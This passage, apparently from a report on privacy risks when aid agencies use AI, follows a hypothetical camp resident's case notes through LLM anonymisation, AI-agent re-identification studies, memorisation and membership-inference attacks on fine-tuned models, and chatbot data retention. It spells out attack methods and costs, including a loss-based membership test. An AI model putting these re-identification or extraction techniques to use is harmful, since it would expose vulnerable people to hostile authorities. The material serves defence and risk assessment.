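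### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

Rewriting a note once doesn't show whether personal details can still be inferred from it. In 2025, Robin Staab and colleagues proposed testing the text by attacking it. A language model guesses personal attributes, such as place and occupation, from the note and identifies the phrases behind each guess. A model then rewrites those phrases, and the guessing starts again. The process stops when the attacking model can infer nothing more or after a set number of rounds.

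On Amina's note, the attacker might infer from the pharmacy, the bridge and the checkpoint that her husband was a pharmacist in a small town near recent fighting. After a few rounds, the note could read:

> A woman depends on a relative, who takes her food aid and hits her when she objects. She sleeps badly. She wants to move but fears he would find her.

The militia could hardly identify Amina from this version. It keeps most of what a study of domestic violence in camps would need, and a model trained on such notes could still learn that abusers take ration cards. But it would be useless for a study of attacks on health workers. No single rewrite can serve both studies, so the agency may do better to make a separate extract for each and avoid giving both to the same recipient.

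The attacker searches only for the attributes listed in its instructions. When Krčo and colleagues gave it all 15 attributes used to build their texts, only 2% of people remained identifiable from plainly stated details. With five of the 15, 44% did, which was no better than many simpler tools. A list written for American chat logs will include income and education but probably not checkpoints, clan, camp block or the date of a detention.

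*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, a system that draws up a new list of identifying attributes for each text. The list starts with eight standard attributes, and a model with web search adds anything else that could identify the person. AURA then runs the attack-and-rewrite loop to find the risky passages, but discards the loop's rewritten text. It blanks those passages in the original, generates several sets of replacements, and scores each set on how much identifying information it leaks and how much information it loses. It selects the set that leaks least, breaking ties in favour of the one that loses less information.

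Li and colleagues compared the methods on real interviews. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The researchers picked 53 in which an AI agent had traced the speaker or a small group that included the speaker. They applied each method to these interviews, then had three agents with web search try again. To measure utility, they counted how many of 4,758 pairs of facts a language model could still recover. Each pair linked something about a speaker's background to something the speaker said.

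| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Paired facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with a list for each text | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Noise on every word, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0% |

The ranges cover the three agents and, for AURA, three underlying models. Detailed instructions, which told the model what to preserve as well as what to change, protected people little better than masking names did. Adding noise gives the worst trade-off between privacy and retained information. At ε = 140 per word, where the formal privacy guarantee is meaningless, the agents identified between 4 and 10 people, and the text still kept only 59% of the paired facts.

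AURA's figures are the best available for rewriting, but they come from a small sample, and nobody knows how well the rewritten text would resist next year's agents. A charity would also have to adapt the method. Two of the three underlying models were open-weight, so the charity could run them itself, but the list for each text came from a model that searches the web. Searching for a pharmacist detained after a battle reveals the story to the search company. Staff who know the conflict could write the list instead. *GRASP* (2026) takes local processing further by training one small model to rewrite the text, attack it and judge what it has lost, without sending anything to an outside provider.

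### How often AI agents find the speaker

Attacks of this kind used to take a skilled investigator hours. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined Anthropic's interviews with 125 scientists. Of the 24 scientists who seemed to describe published work, an AI agent linked six to specific publications, including single-author theses, where the interviewee is the named author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50, so someone could try a thousand case notes for under $500.

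Anthropic answered that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". An aid agency can't make that argument, because the people it helps can rarely consent freely.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection. They also tested 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their real names to their accounts. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent who each person was. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link to their own profiles are easier to trace than people who hide. Wrong matches also matter in humanitarian work, because an armed group that acted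 on one would go after the wrong family.

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the interview matches, because the published data has no names to check against. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, October 2026) ran repeated attacks on all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. Forty-three matches (3.4%) passed.

To get a test with known answers, Wen and Li then built 822 synthetic interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on a public Reddit forum and linked to their own web pages. One language model collected facts from those pages, and another wrote an interview in which the person talks about using AI at work. The interviews hint at employers and publications without naming them, and reviewers removed the remaining identifiers. Human judges who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time,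 which is no better than guessing.

Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning effort and web search access. The best five identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can run without a provider's safeguards. Without web access, three open-weight models still identified 15–28% of people from what they had learned in training, so turning off search doesn't protect someone well known.

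For the six strongest configurations, 89–97% of the names the agents gave with high confidence were correct. An attacker with thousands of transcripts could therefore discard the less confident answers and act on the rest.

### Masked names, false details and privacy instructions

Wen and Li tried to protect 143 of the interviews that at least one configuration had solved. They ran 12 of the configurations on each version.

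| Protection | Average share of people identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names masked with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Names masked, then text paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Risky passages removed | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |
| Model told to protect privacy | 21.6% |

The average for masked names understates the danger, because an attacker can try several models. For 85.3% of the masked interviews, at least one of the 12 models still succeeded. Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, because a job description combined with a project and a period of years may contain no names.

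Wen and Li trained a small open-weight model on records of earlier attacks to identify the phrases that had led agents to the right person. Deleting the phrases it identified removed only 2.6% of the text. Aid agencies have no such records, and records of attacks on professionals with web pages would be poor training data for notes about camps.

Replacing real details with false ones would turn the pharmacy in Velin into a bakery in another town. The method stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. On others, some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person. The more basic problem in aid work is that the method puts untrue statements in a file. A caseworker could act on them, a model trained on the notes would learn from them, and the invented baker might resemble a real one. The method could suit a demonstration data set that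 everyone knows is fictional, but not a record used to make decisions.

Privacy instructions lowered the average identification rate most, but they act on the model rather than the text, and an attacker such as a militia would leave them out. When Wen and Li added a few sentences telling each model not to identify anyone, two configurations named nobody correctly, while Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, identified people slightly more successfully than before. An agency can add such instructions to its own tools to prevent the accidental identifications that *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* observed, but only as a partial measure. In 37% of the cases where a model gave no name, the name had already appeared in its search results, and the searches had gone to an outside company.

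### People with little on the web

The same attack identified the speaker in 3.4% of real interviews and up to 48% of synthetic ones, probably in large part because everyone in the synthetic set has web pages that match what they say. Within that set, counting only confident answers, the attack identified 51% of professors but 6% of actors, averaged across configurations. A film credit is shared by a whole cast, so it narrows the search less than a research topic that points to one person.

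Most people in Sarel camp have less information about them online than any actor does, so an agent searching the public internet would rarely find them. The exceptions are people a government may particularly want to find, such as journalists, doctors, activists and former officials. A photograph in a charity's fundraising appeal or a relative's post about a missing pharmacist could also be enough to identify someone.

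A hostile authority can use its own registers, leaked files or informers instead of the internet. These sources cover fewer people, which makes matching easier. Lermen and colleagues measured this effect by matching professional profiles to anonymous forum accounts. With 90% of its answers correct, their method found 68% of the right accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Sarel camp has 1,200 households. A ration list contains much less to match against than years of forum posts, but the men at Karo checkpoint know the husband's occupation and the month they detained him, and Amina's masked note still includes his occupation.

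None of these studies tests an attacker with local knowledge, so their low figures for people without web pages don't measure that risk. According to Krčo and colleagues, British guidance already asks organisations to consider what a motivated intruder could find out, including with language models. In a camp, a neighbour is the more realistic intruder. An agency could test for this by asking a trusted member of staff from the same district, who already has permission to read the files, to try to identify the people in 50 treated notes. If she recognises five, the treatment has failed, even if an AI agent could identify no one.

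### Arabic, Pashto and other languages of aid work

Most of these results are for English text. Krčo and colleagues repeated part of their test on plainly stated details in other languages. After Presidio masked the text, 48% of people could be re-identified in English, compared with 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. When GPT-4.1 did the masking, the share was between 24% and 26% in all three languages.

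In some respects, names are harder to recognise in Arabic than in any of these. Arabic has no capital letters to mark a name, and many names are also ordinary words, such as Amal (hope). Developers mostly train their models on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents, but people speak and text in dialects that differ a good deal from it.

*Konooz* (Jarrar, Hamad and Khalilia, 2025) tested four recognition models on public posts and comments in 15 Arabic dialects and on news articles in standard Arabic. It measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of items a model finds with the share of its finds that are right. The best model scored 92% on text like its training data but 68% on Lebanese, 66% on Yemeni, 62% on Sudanese and 55% on Syrian. These scores cover 21 kinds of item, including dates and laws. The score for people's names was higher,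 at about 73% across the whole collection, but that still leaves many errors for a tool meant to hide survivors' identities.

Projects already use such models on data from people in distress. *CARE* (2026), which trains an assistant for online counsellors, masked chats from Arabic speakers with a recogniser built for Modern Standard Arabic. People are unlikely to write to a counsellor in this formal Arabic, so the recogniser may well have missed some names.

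A study of Lebanon's national suicide helpline, *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), relied less on masking because the recordings never left the helpline. On-site software adjusted for the Levantine dialect transcribed the calls, and an Arabic model removed names and other direct identifiers before the analysts received the text. If the model missed a name, the analysts might see it, but they would not have the caller's voice. Agencies that send text to a hosted model don't have this second safeguard.

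Name recognition works far worse in Pashto. Rahman (2026), in *PashtoCorp*, collected 1.25 billion words of Pashto and trained a language model further on them. The model's F1 score for recognising names and places rose from 19% to 21%, which is still too low for agencies to rely on it to anonymise text.

The main new collections don't even include tests for Dari or Swahili. REDACT covers 25 languages, including Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, but not Dari, Pashto or Swahili. *DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 languages and leaves out the same three, though its invented therapy sessions, emergency calls and police reports are closer to aid work. It also labels indirect identifiers only in part, because annotators find it hard to agree on them. A tool could therefore score perfectly on *DialogPII* and still leave the pharmacy, the bridge and the checkpoint in Amina's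 note.

Large language models will probably work better than specialised recognisers in these languages, as they did in all 25 that Vats and colleagues tested. Adding pattern-matching rules helps further. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) combined the two for 13 locales with little training data and scored 17% higher than with language models alone. The rules suit identifiers with a fixed local format, such as registration numbers, and an agency can write the rules itself.

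Before trusting any tool in a new language, an agency should have native speakers mark every name in a sample of its own notes and count how many the tool misses. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if the tool catches all of 300 names, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, it would leave about 300 names in 10,000 notes with three names each.

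## What a trained model can reveal about the people in its data

Training a model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until they fit the agency's records. Deleting the table or notes afterwards doesn't change those numbers, so someone who can query the model or copy its file may still be able to find out who was in the data or recover parts of what the agency recorded.

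### How a language model memorises a phone number

Suppose a charity fine-tunes a language model, or trains an existing model further, on its case notes so that the model can draft notes in the charity's style. The training software takes a passage from a note, has the model predict each next word, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct word more probable. Many words follow patterns that thousands of notes share, such as "card" after "ration", but the digits of Amina Daro's phone number follow no pattern. The software can reduce the error on those digits only by recording them in the parameters, which researchers call memorisation. If somebody later enters the words that came before the number, the model may complete the sentence with the number.

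In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models reproduce contact details from their training data. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 training examples, repeating each value between one and 50 times, and fine-tuned four small models of one to two billion parameters with three passes through the data. They then prompted each model with the text before each value and counted how often the model produced the value.

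| Model | In the data once | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 16% | 64% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1% | 47% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 62% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 46% |

A client's phone number can easily appear ten times in a case file, because caseworkers copy it from note to note. The test repeated the surrounding passage word for word, so a number that appears in ten different sentences may be harder to extract. VaultGemma's developers trained it with differential privacy, but this protects only the data they used, not any notes a charity later trains it on.

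Training settings matter as much as the choice of model. When Noor and colleagues used the settings that gave each model the best results on its tasks, Gemma 3 reproduced about 30% of the values that appeared only once in the data, though the figure varied widely between runs. VaultGemma reproduced 96% of the values that appeared ten times.

Larger models memorise more. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), memorisation grows roughly with the logarithm of a model's size. Choosing a smaller model helps, but it can also reduce performance. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a Llama model with one billion parameters memorised less text than one with three billion, but did worse on other tasks.

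Repeated passes through the data are a particular problem for small organisations, which have few records and so train on each one many times. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports near-perfect memorisation after 16 passes, whether the training set had 200 examples or 3,200. The test was to predict each next word from the correct text so far, which is easier than extraction. But the paper also found that repeating a small set can train a model better than adding new examples, so developers have a good reason to do it. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) measured how much of each text the model could reproduce after every pass, and found that fragments tend to appear before the whole passage. An agency could run the same check during training, then stop when fragments appear or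 remove the texts concerned.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attack used to find out whether a given person's record was used to train a model. The harm depends on who is in the data. If an agency trains a model on everyone in Sarel camp, learning that Amina was included tells an attacker only that she lives there. But if an HIV clinic trains a model on its patients, her inclusion alone reveals her diagnosis. Similarly, a husband who finds out that his wife's record is in a shelter's training data learns from that alone that she asked for help.

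The attack relies on a model's tendency to predict its training records better than other records of the same kind. For a text with n words, the attacker first computes the model's average error, or loss:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first word, and so on. A low loss might only mean that the text is ordinary, so the attacker also computes the loss under a reference model that never saw the charity's data, such as the original model before fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model's loss is lower by more than some threshold, the attacker concludes that the text was in the training data. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more people.

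Researchers usually set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags 1% of outsiders, then count how many real members it finds. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports a new attack that found 66.3% of members, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack, when tested on GPT-2, a small older model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The new attack uses only the words that the model predicts wrongly. After "detained at", for example, the model's first choice might be "home", but if Amina's note was in the training data, the model will give "Karo" a higher probability than it otherwise would. The attack needs only two model runs per text and no training, so repeating it thousands of times takes little compute.

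Those rates matter most when an attacker has a list of people to check. Suppose a shelter has trained a model on the files of 500 women, and an attacker tests 10,000 women from the same district, including all 500. At the new attack's rates, he would flag about 332 clients and 95 women who never contacted the shelter, so 78% of the women he flags would be clients. With the earlier attack, he would flag about 88 clients and 95 other women, so fewer than half would be clients. In both cases, the women he wrongly flags are in danger too.

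Results vary widely with the data. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) includes tests of an attack that uses only the loss, without a reference model. Against three models of about three billion parameters, the attack found 2–4% of members in a healthcare data set and 17–27% in a set of medical instructions, again with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Nobody can tell in advance which data set a charity's notes will resemble.

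The attacker in such tests also has the exact text. A violent husband doesn't have the caseworker's notes, so his wife has some protection. She has less if the model was trained on a table, because he can fill in most of the fields himself.

An agency that tests its own model should test for extraction as well as membership. Noor and colleagues checked whether three measures of memorisation, including a recent membership attack, could predict which planted values would come out of a model. The measures scored between 0.54 and 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

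### Removing duplicates

The easiest defence is to remove repeated records before training. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises earlier research in which removing duplicates from language models' large training sets reduced memorisation and often improved performance. Removing double registrations from a beneficiary register will probably have the same benefits.

Case notes are harder to deduplicate. If a caseworker visits Amina 50 times, her file contains 50 different notes, and keeping only one would remove the record of how her case developed. Replacing her name and number with a code in every note takes little work, but the notes would still repeat the pharmacy, the checkpoint and the brother-in-law. The results for Gemma 3 also show that a model can reproduce a value that appears only once in its training data.

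### Training with clipped and noised gradients

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change a result, also works for training. For each example, the training software computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to fit that example better. Private training shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed length C, which is called clipping, then adds random noise before updating the parameters:

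update = [clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + clip(g_B) + noise] / B

Here g₁ to g_B are the gradients of the B examples in one batch, and the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to C. Clipping limits the influence of an unusual record, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

Noor and colleagues first tested clipping on its own. It barely affected accuracy, and Llama reproduced only 2% of the values that appeared ten times, down from 64% without clipping. But Llama again reproduced every value that appeared 50 times, and Gemma 3 reproduced 83% of them, up from 62% without clipping.

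With noise added at ε = 5, none of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded, and sampling ten outputs for each value didn't help. Membership attacks did no better than guessing. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results, since ε = 5 allows an attacker to go from 50% to more than 99% certainty that a particular example was in the training data. A better attack might therefore succeed. The guarantee also applies to each example rather than each person, and privacy losses add up, so it is almost worthless for a woman with 50 notes. A charity could instead clip the combined gradient of all her notes, but the model would then learn less from them.

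Accuracy fell sharply. The table shows two of the tasks. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time on the first, which has four possible answers, and 33% on the second, which has three.

| Model | News topic, ordinary training | News topic, private | Whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary training | Whether one sentence follows from another, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
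| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Choosing the settings for each model reduced the losses on both tasks for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but not for Llama. At the same ε, Gemma 3's score on news topics fell only from 91.6% to 86.0%, while Llama's fell from 90.1% to 76.0%. Finding such settings takes an engineer and many trial runs, which most charities can't afford.

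The noise reduces accuracy most when the data set is small, just as noise added to an agency's counts distorts the figures for small villages most. In an average of n records, one record can move the result by about C/n, so the noise has to be on the order of C/(nε). A shelter with 300 files would need about 250 times as much noise as an organisation with 75,000. Training takes many steps instead of one average, but the noise grows in much the same way as the data set shrinks. The shelter could choose a larger ε, which weakens the guarantee, or a simpler model with fewer parameters. Accuracy falls more for small groups within a data set, because their records differ from the rest and tend to have long gradients, which clipping shortens.

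### Federated learning

If 20 shelters shared one model, each woman's record would be one among 6,000 instead of one among 300, and the noise could be about a twentieth as large relative to the data. Federated learning lets shelters train a shared model without collecting their files in one place. A coordinator sends every shelter the same starting model. Each shelter trains it on its own computer and sends back only the updated parameters. The coordinator averages these parameters, giving more weight to shelters with more files, and sends out the result for the next round.

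Each shelter's files stay in place, but the updates it sends to the coordinator carry information about them. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that an attacker who sees the gradients from a small batch can reconstruct the images or text used to compute them. Secure aggregation reduces this risk. The shelters add random numbers to their updates, and these numbers cancel out when the updates are summed, so the coordinator learns only the total. With three shelters, though, two that colluded could subtract their own updates from the total and recover the third's.

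Secure aggregation doesn't protect the finished model, which every participant receives and which can memorise phone numbers like any other model. The shelters still need to add noise and agree on how to do it. If each shelter added enough to protect its own update without relying on the others, the total noise would be about 4.5 times as large as if they added it once to the sum of the updates.

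The method also produces a less accurate model when the sites' data differ. In 2018, Yue Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by up to 55% in an extreme test where each site had examples of only one category. Shelters are more alike than that, but one may record threats in detail while another only ticks a box. If the model does badly, nobody can open all the files to find out why. A hostile participant could also send updates designed to damage the model.

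### When a model counts as anonymous

EU data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a charity under the GDPR needs to know whether its model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, advises in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators should judge each model separately. A model built to give out personal data about the people in its training set can never be anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if, for every person in the data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data from the parameters and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment has to cover access by people who were never meant to have the model.

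The organisation must document how it reached its conclusion. Relevant evidence includes how it selected and reduced the data, whether it used differential privacy, how many parameters the model has relative to the amount of training data, and which attacks it tested. A model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to others. If the documentation doesn't convince the regulator, that alone may mean the organisation has broken the law.

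The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) is a draft whose consultation closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft makes anonymity depend on who holds the data, so the same model or table could be anonymous for a university and personal data for a ministry. An organisation may normally assume that others obey the law, but not where there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, an exception that matters in a war zone. The EDPB also warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motive, and expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper.

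General findings don't make a model personal data, even if someone applies them to a family that was never in the register. Under the draft, an inference counts against anonymity only if it depends on the person's own record. An organisation can check this by removing the record and seeing whether the inference still works. Membership inference depends on the record by definition.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gives more practical advice in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). It lists warning signs, including duplicates or rare records in the training data, many parameters relative to the data, and fine-tuning on personal data. One example is a model that predicts lung cancer risk from where patients live, their habits and their medical history. Few patients come from certain areas, so an attacker might use the scores to learn whether one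 of them has cancer. The CNIL considers these rare records reason enough to require attack tests. By that standard, almost any model trained on a register with small minorities would need these tests too.

### What a deletion request requires

If Amina asks an agency to delete her data and has grounds under the GDPR, the agency must remove her from any training table it still has. Her right also extends to the model, unless the model is anonymous. According to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), organisations generally can't yet find everything that a complex model has memorised about one person. They can query the model for traces of her data, and if they can't rule out memorisation, they should tell her so. They may also ask her for helpful information, including queries that she believes reveal her data. That request is reasonable for a politician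 who has found false claims about himself in a chatbot, but less so for Amina, who has probably never seen the model.

The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without her record. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data against the cost of retraining, and accepts that retraining a large language model may be disproportionate. Output filters are a cheaper but imperfect alternative. A charity's poverty-scoring model may take only minutes to retrain, so the charity would have little excuse not to do it. Some models, such as support vector machines, store training records that the charity can find and delete, but it would still have to retrain the model to get a working one.

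An agency that has deleted its training table to protect people can't use it to retrain the model. The CNIL doesn't require organisations to keep data just to answer such requests. An agency might keep the table encrypted and offline for as long as it uses the model, or set a date for deleting the table and retiring the model.

An earlier version of the guidance, CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), allows organisations to retrain periodically and handle several requests together. The usual deadline is one month, with up to two more months for complex cases. Combining requests also protects the people who make them, because someone with both the old and new versions of a model can compare them to work out whose record was removed, as Min Chen and colleagues showed in 2021. This is easiest when only one record was removed.

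If an organisation trained a model on data it had no right to use, regulators can order it to erase the data set or, where proportionate, the model itself.

### A vulnerability score for a partner

Suppose an agency trains a model on its register of 12,000 households to predict the vulnerability rating, from 0 to 100, that caseworkers gave each household. The model uses 20 fields, including age, language, camp block, household size and whether a relative is in detention. The agency gives a partner the model file so the partner can rank its own applicants, and tells its donors that it has shared no personal data.

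The file contains the names of the fields and probably the possible answers, so it reveals that the agency asks about detention. It also contains general findings, such as how much a detained relative raises the score. It may contain individual records as well, depending on the type of model.

Suppose the model is a random forest, which averages the scores from many decision trees. Each tree puts a household through a series of tests that lead to a branch with a score. The default settings in scikit-learn, a widely used free library, build 100 trees and keep splitting each one until all the households on a branch have the same score, often because only one household is left. Each tree trains on a random sample that includes about 63% of the households.

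Caseworkers rated Amina's household 83, and no other household has her combination of answers. If an employee of the partner enters her details, about 63 of the 100 trees return exactly 83, because they trained on her record. For a family that isn't in the register, the trees match the details to different households and return scattered scores. The employee can therefore tell that Amina is in the register and how her caseworker rated her. If he doesn't know whether her husband is in detention, he can try both answers and see which one leads more trees to return the same score.

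Under the EDPB's draft, this model is very likely personal data for the partner, which works in the same camp and knows many of the families. A contract clause forbidding such tests wouldn't change that, because under the draft a contractual ban isn't equal to a legal one. The model also counts as personal data if the partner is likely to pass the file to a ministry that could identify people. The agency therefore needs a legal basis for sharing the model and has to tell the partner when someone's record is deleted. The EDPB expects the partner, like any organisation that takes over such a model, to check whether the developer used the training data lawfully.

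The agency can reduce the leak without much mathematics. It could require at least 50 households on every branch, which would prevent any tree from returning one family's rating but would make scores less precise for unusual families. It could replace the forest with a points table of 20 or 30 weights, which can store far less about individual records, though a weight for a language that only five households speak would still describe those five. Or it could keep the model in-house and score households that the partner submits, returning only "high", "medium" or "low" and limiting the number of queries. The partner would then have to send the agency details of its own applicants, including people who had never chosen to deal with the agency.

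## Chatbots and writing assistants that receive case data

A charity can expose its case files without training or sharing any model. A caseworker who pastes a case note into a chatbot sends a copy to the company that runs the chatbot, often without anyone else at the charity knowing.

Suppose Amina Daro's caseworker has to write a letter in English, her third language, to the office that approves moves between camps. She copies the note of 12 May into her own ChatGPT account and asks for a formal letter.

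### Where the note goes

The first copy is in the caseworker's chat history, which opens on every phone and computer where she has logged in. A soldier who takes her unlocked phone at a checkpoint can read about the pharmacist and the bridge. Encryption protects the text on its way to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so the phone company can see only that she used the service. OpenAI then decrypts the text because the model can't process it in encrypted form.

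Under its terms for personal accounts, OpenAI stores chats on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. A limited number of employees and contractors may read them to investigate abuse, help users, handle legal matters or improve models. Depending on the caseworker's settings, OpenAI may also train its models on the note and the letter. A model probably won't memorise a phone number that appears once in its training data, but the tests on Gemma 3 showed that it can. Ordinary chats can also create "memories", details that ChatGPT uses in later conversations, so a detail about Amina could appear in a letter for another family.

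If the caseworker deletes the chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, but may keep it for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed identifying details and unlinked the chat from her account. Even with those details removed, the chat could still mention the pharmacy and the checkpoint. A "temporary chat" isn't saved in her history or used for training, but OpenAI may keep it for up to 30 days for safety.

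### What the provider keeps under each plan

Organisations can buy versions with stricter terms. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but only some business plans let the organisation decide how long OpenAI keeps that data. The table also covers a 2025 court order and the API, through which other software sends text to a model.

| Version | Does OpenAI train on the text? | How long does OpenAI keep it? | Did the 2025 order apply? |
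|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Depends on the user's settings | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Business (formerly Team) | Not by default | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Not by default | As long as the organisation chooses, then up to 30 days | No |
| API, standard terms | Not by default | Usually up to 30 days in safety logs, longer for some features | Yes |
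| API with zero data retention | Not by default | Not after answering, except for some features | No |
| Open-weight model on the charity's own machine | No | OpenAI never receives it | No |

OpenAI's standard API keeps prompts because the company checks its logs for misuse. With zero data retention, OpenAI discards the prompt and the answer once it has processed the request, but only eligible API customers can get this (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). A charity with four employees is more likely to have a personal or Business plan.

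Providers can also withdraw zero retention for particular models, and OpenAI reserves the right to do so. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic soon let eligible companies use Fable 5 without retention while it prepared a system that would keep the data on customers' own servers or with approved cloud companies.

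Both companies want to detect misuse that is visible only across many requests. OpenAI is testing a system that looks for such patterns automatically and sends the company a narrow warning signal instead of the text. Customers must provide their own storage and meet further technical requirements, which will be hard for a small charity. Any agency that relies on zero retention should check the terms again whenever it changes models.

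### How a newspaper's lawsuit kept deleted chats

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for training models on its articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, in case they held evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered chats that users had deleted themselves. It did not affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI did not store their data.

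OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to preserve the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to websites the news companies had listed.

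The exception depended on where the user was, not where the employer was based. If an employee of a Paris charity deleted a chat in Paris in June 2025, the agreement let OpenAI erase it, but if a colleague in Chad deleted one the same day, OpenAI had to keep it. In October 2025 the company said that only a small legal and security team could open the stored chats, and that it was not then handing them to anyone.

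The same litigation gave outsiders access to other chats. The Times at first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, and a magistrate judge later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that she considered three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting use of the material. A district judge upheld her decision in January 2026. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied, under access controls meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant chats.

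Any one chat had less than a one in 500 chance of being among them. But a copyright dispute between two American companies, neither of which had any interest in refugees, was enough to override a promise to delete. A government that wanted a particular caseworker's chats would ask for them by name, so those odds would not apply.

### Work without rules

Many aid workers use these tools without a formal AI policy from their employers. In a 2025 survey by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, 93% of 2,539 aid workers in 144 countries had used AI, while 22% worked under a formal AI policy. If everyone answered both questions, at least 71% had used AI without such a policy. People interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, so the true share of users may be lower. The survey also doesn't show how many entered beneficiary data.

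In 2023, a worker at a child protection department in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The worker's manager signed the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, a lawyer for the department noticed the report's odd language and weak risk assessment.

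The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes the worst error in a court report. The department had information that the father used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The court report mentioned this, but elsewhere it listed the doll among "age-appropriate toys" as a strength of the parents' care. The department withdrew the report and submitted another, and the error did not change any decision about the child. The mother, the father and a carer said they felt anxious or overwhelmed when they learned that OpenAI had their information.

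The worker admitted using ChatGPT but claimed to have removed names first, which the regulator didn't believe. Colleagues described a demonstration in which the worker typed in clients' names, and the passages that looked machine-written were full of names. The worker had also wanted to save time, so they were unlikely to have removed every name and then put it back.

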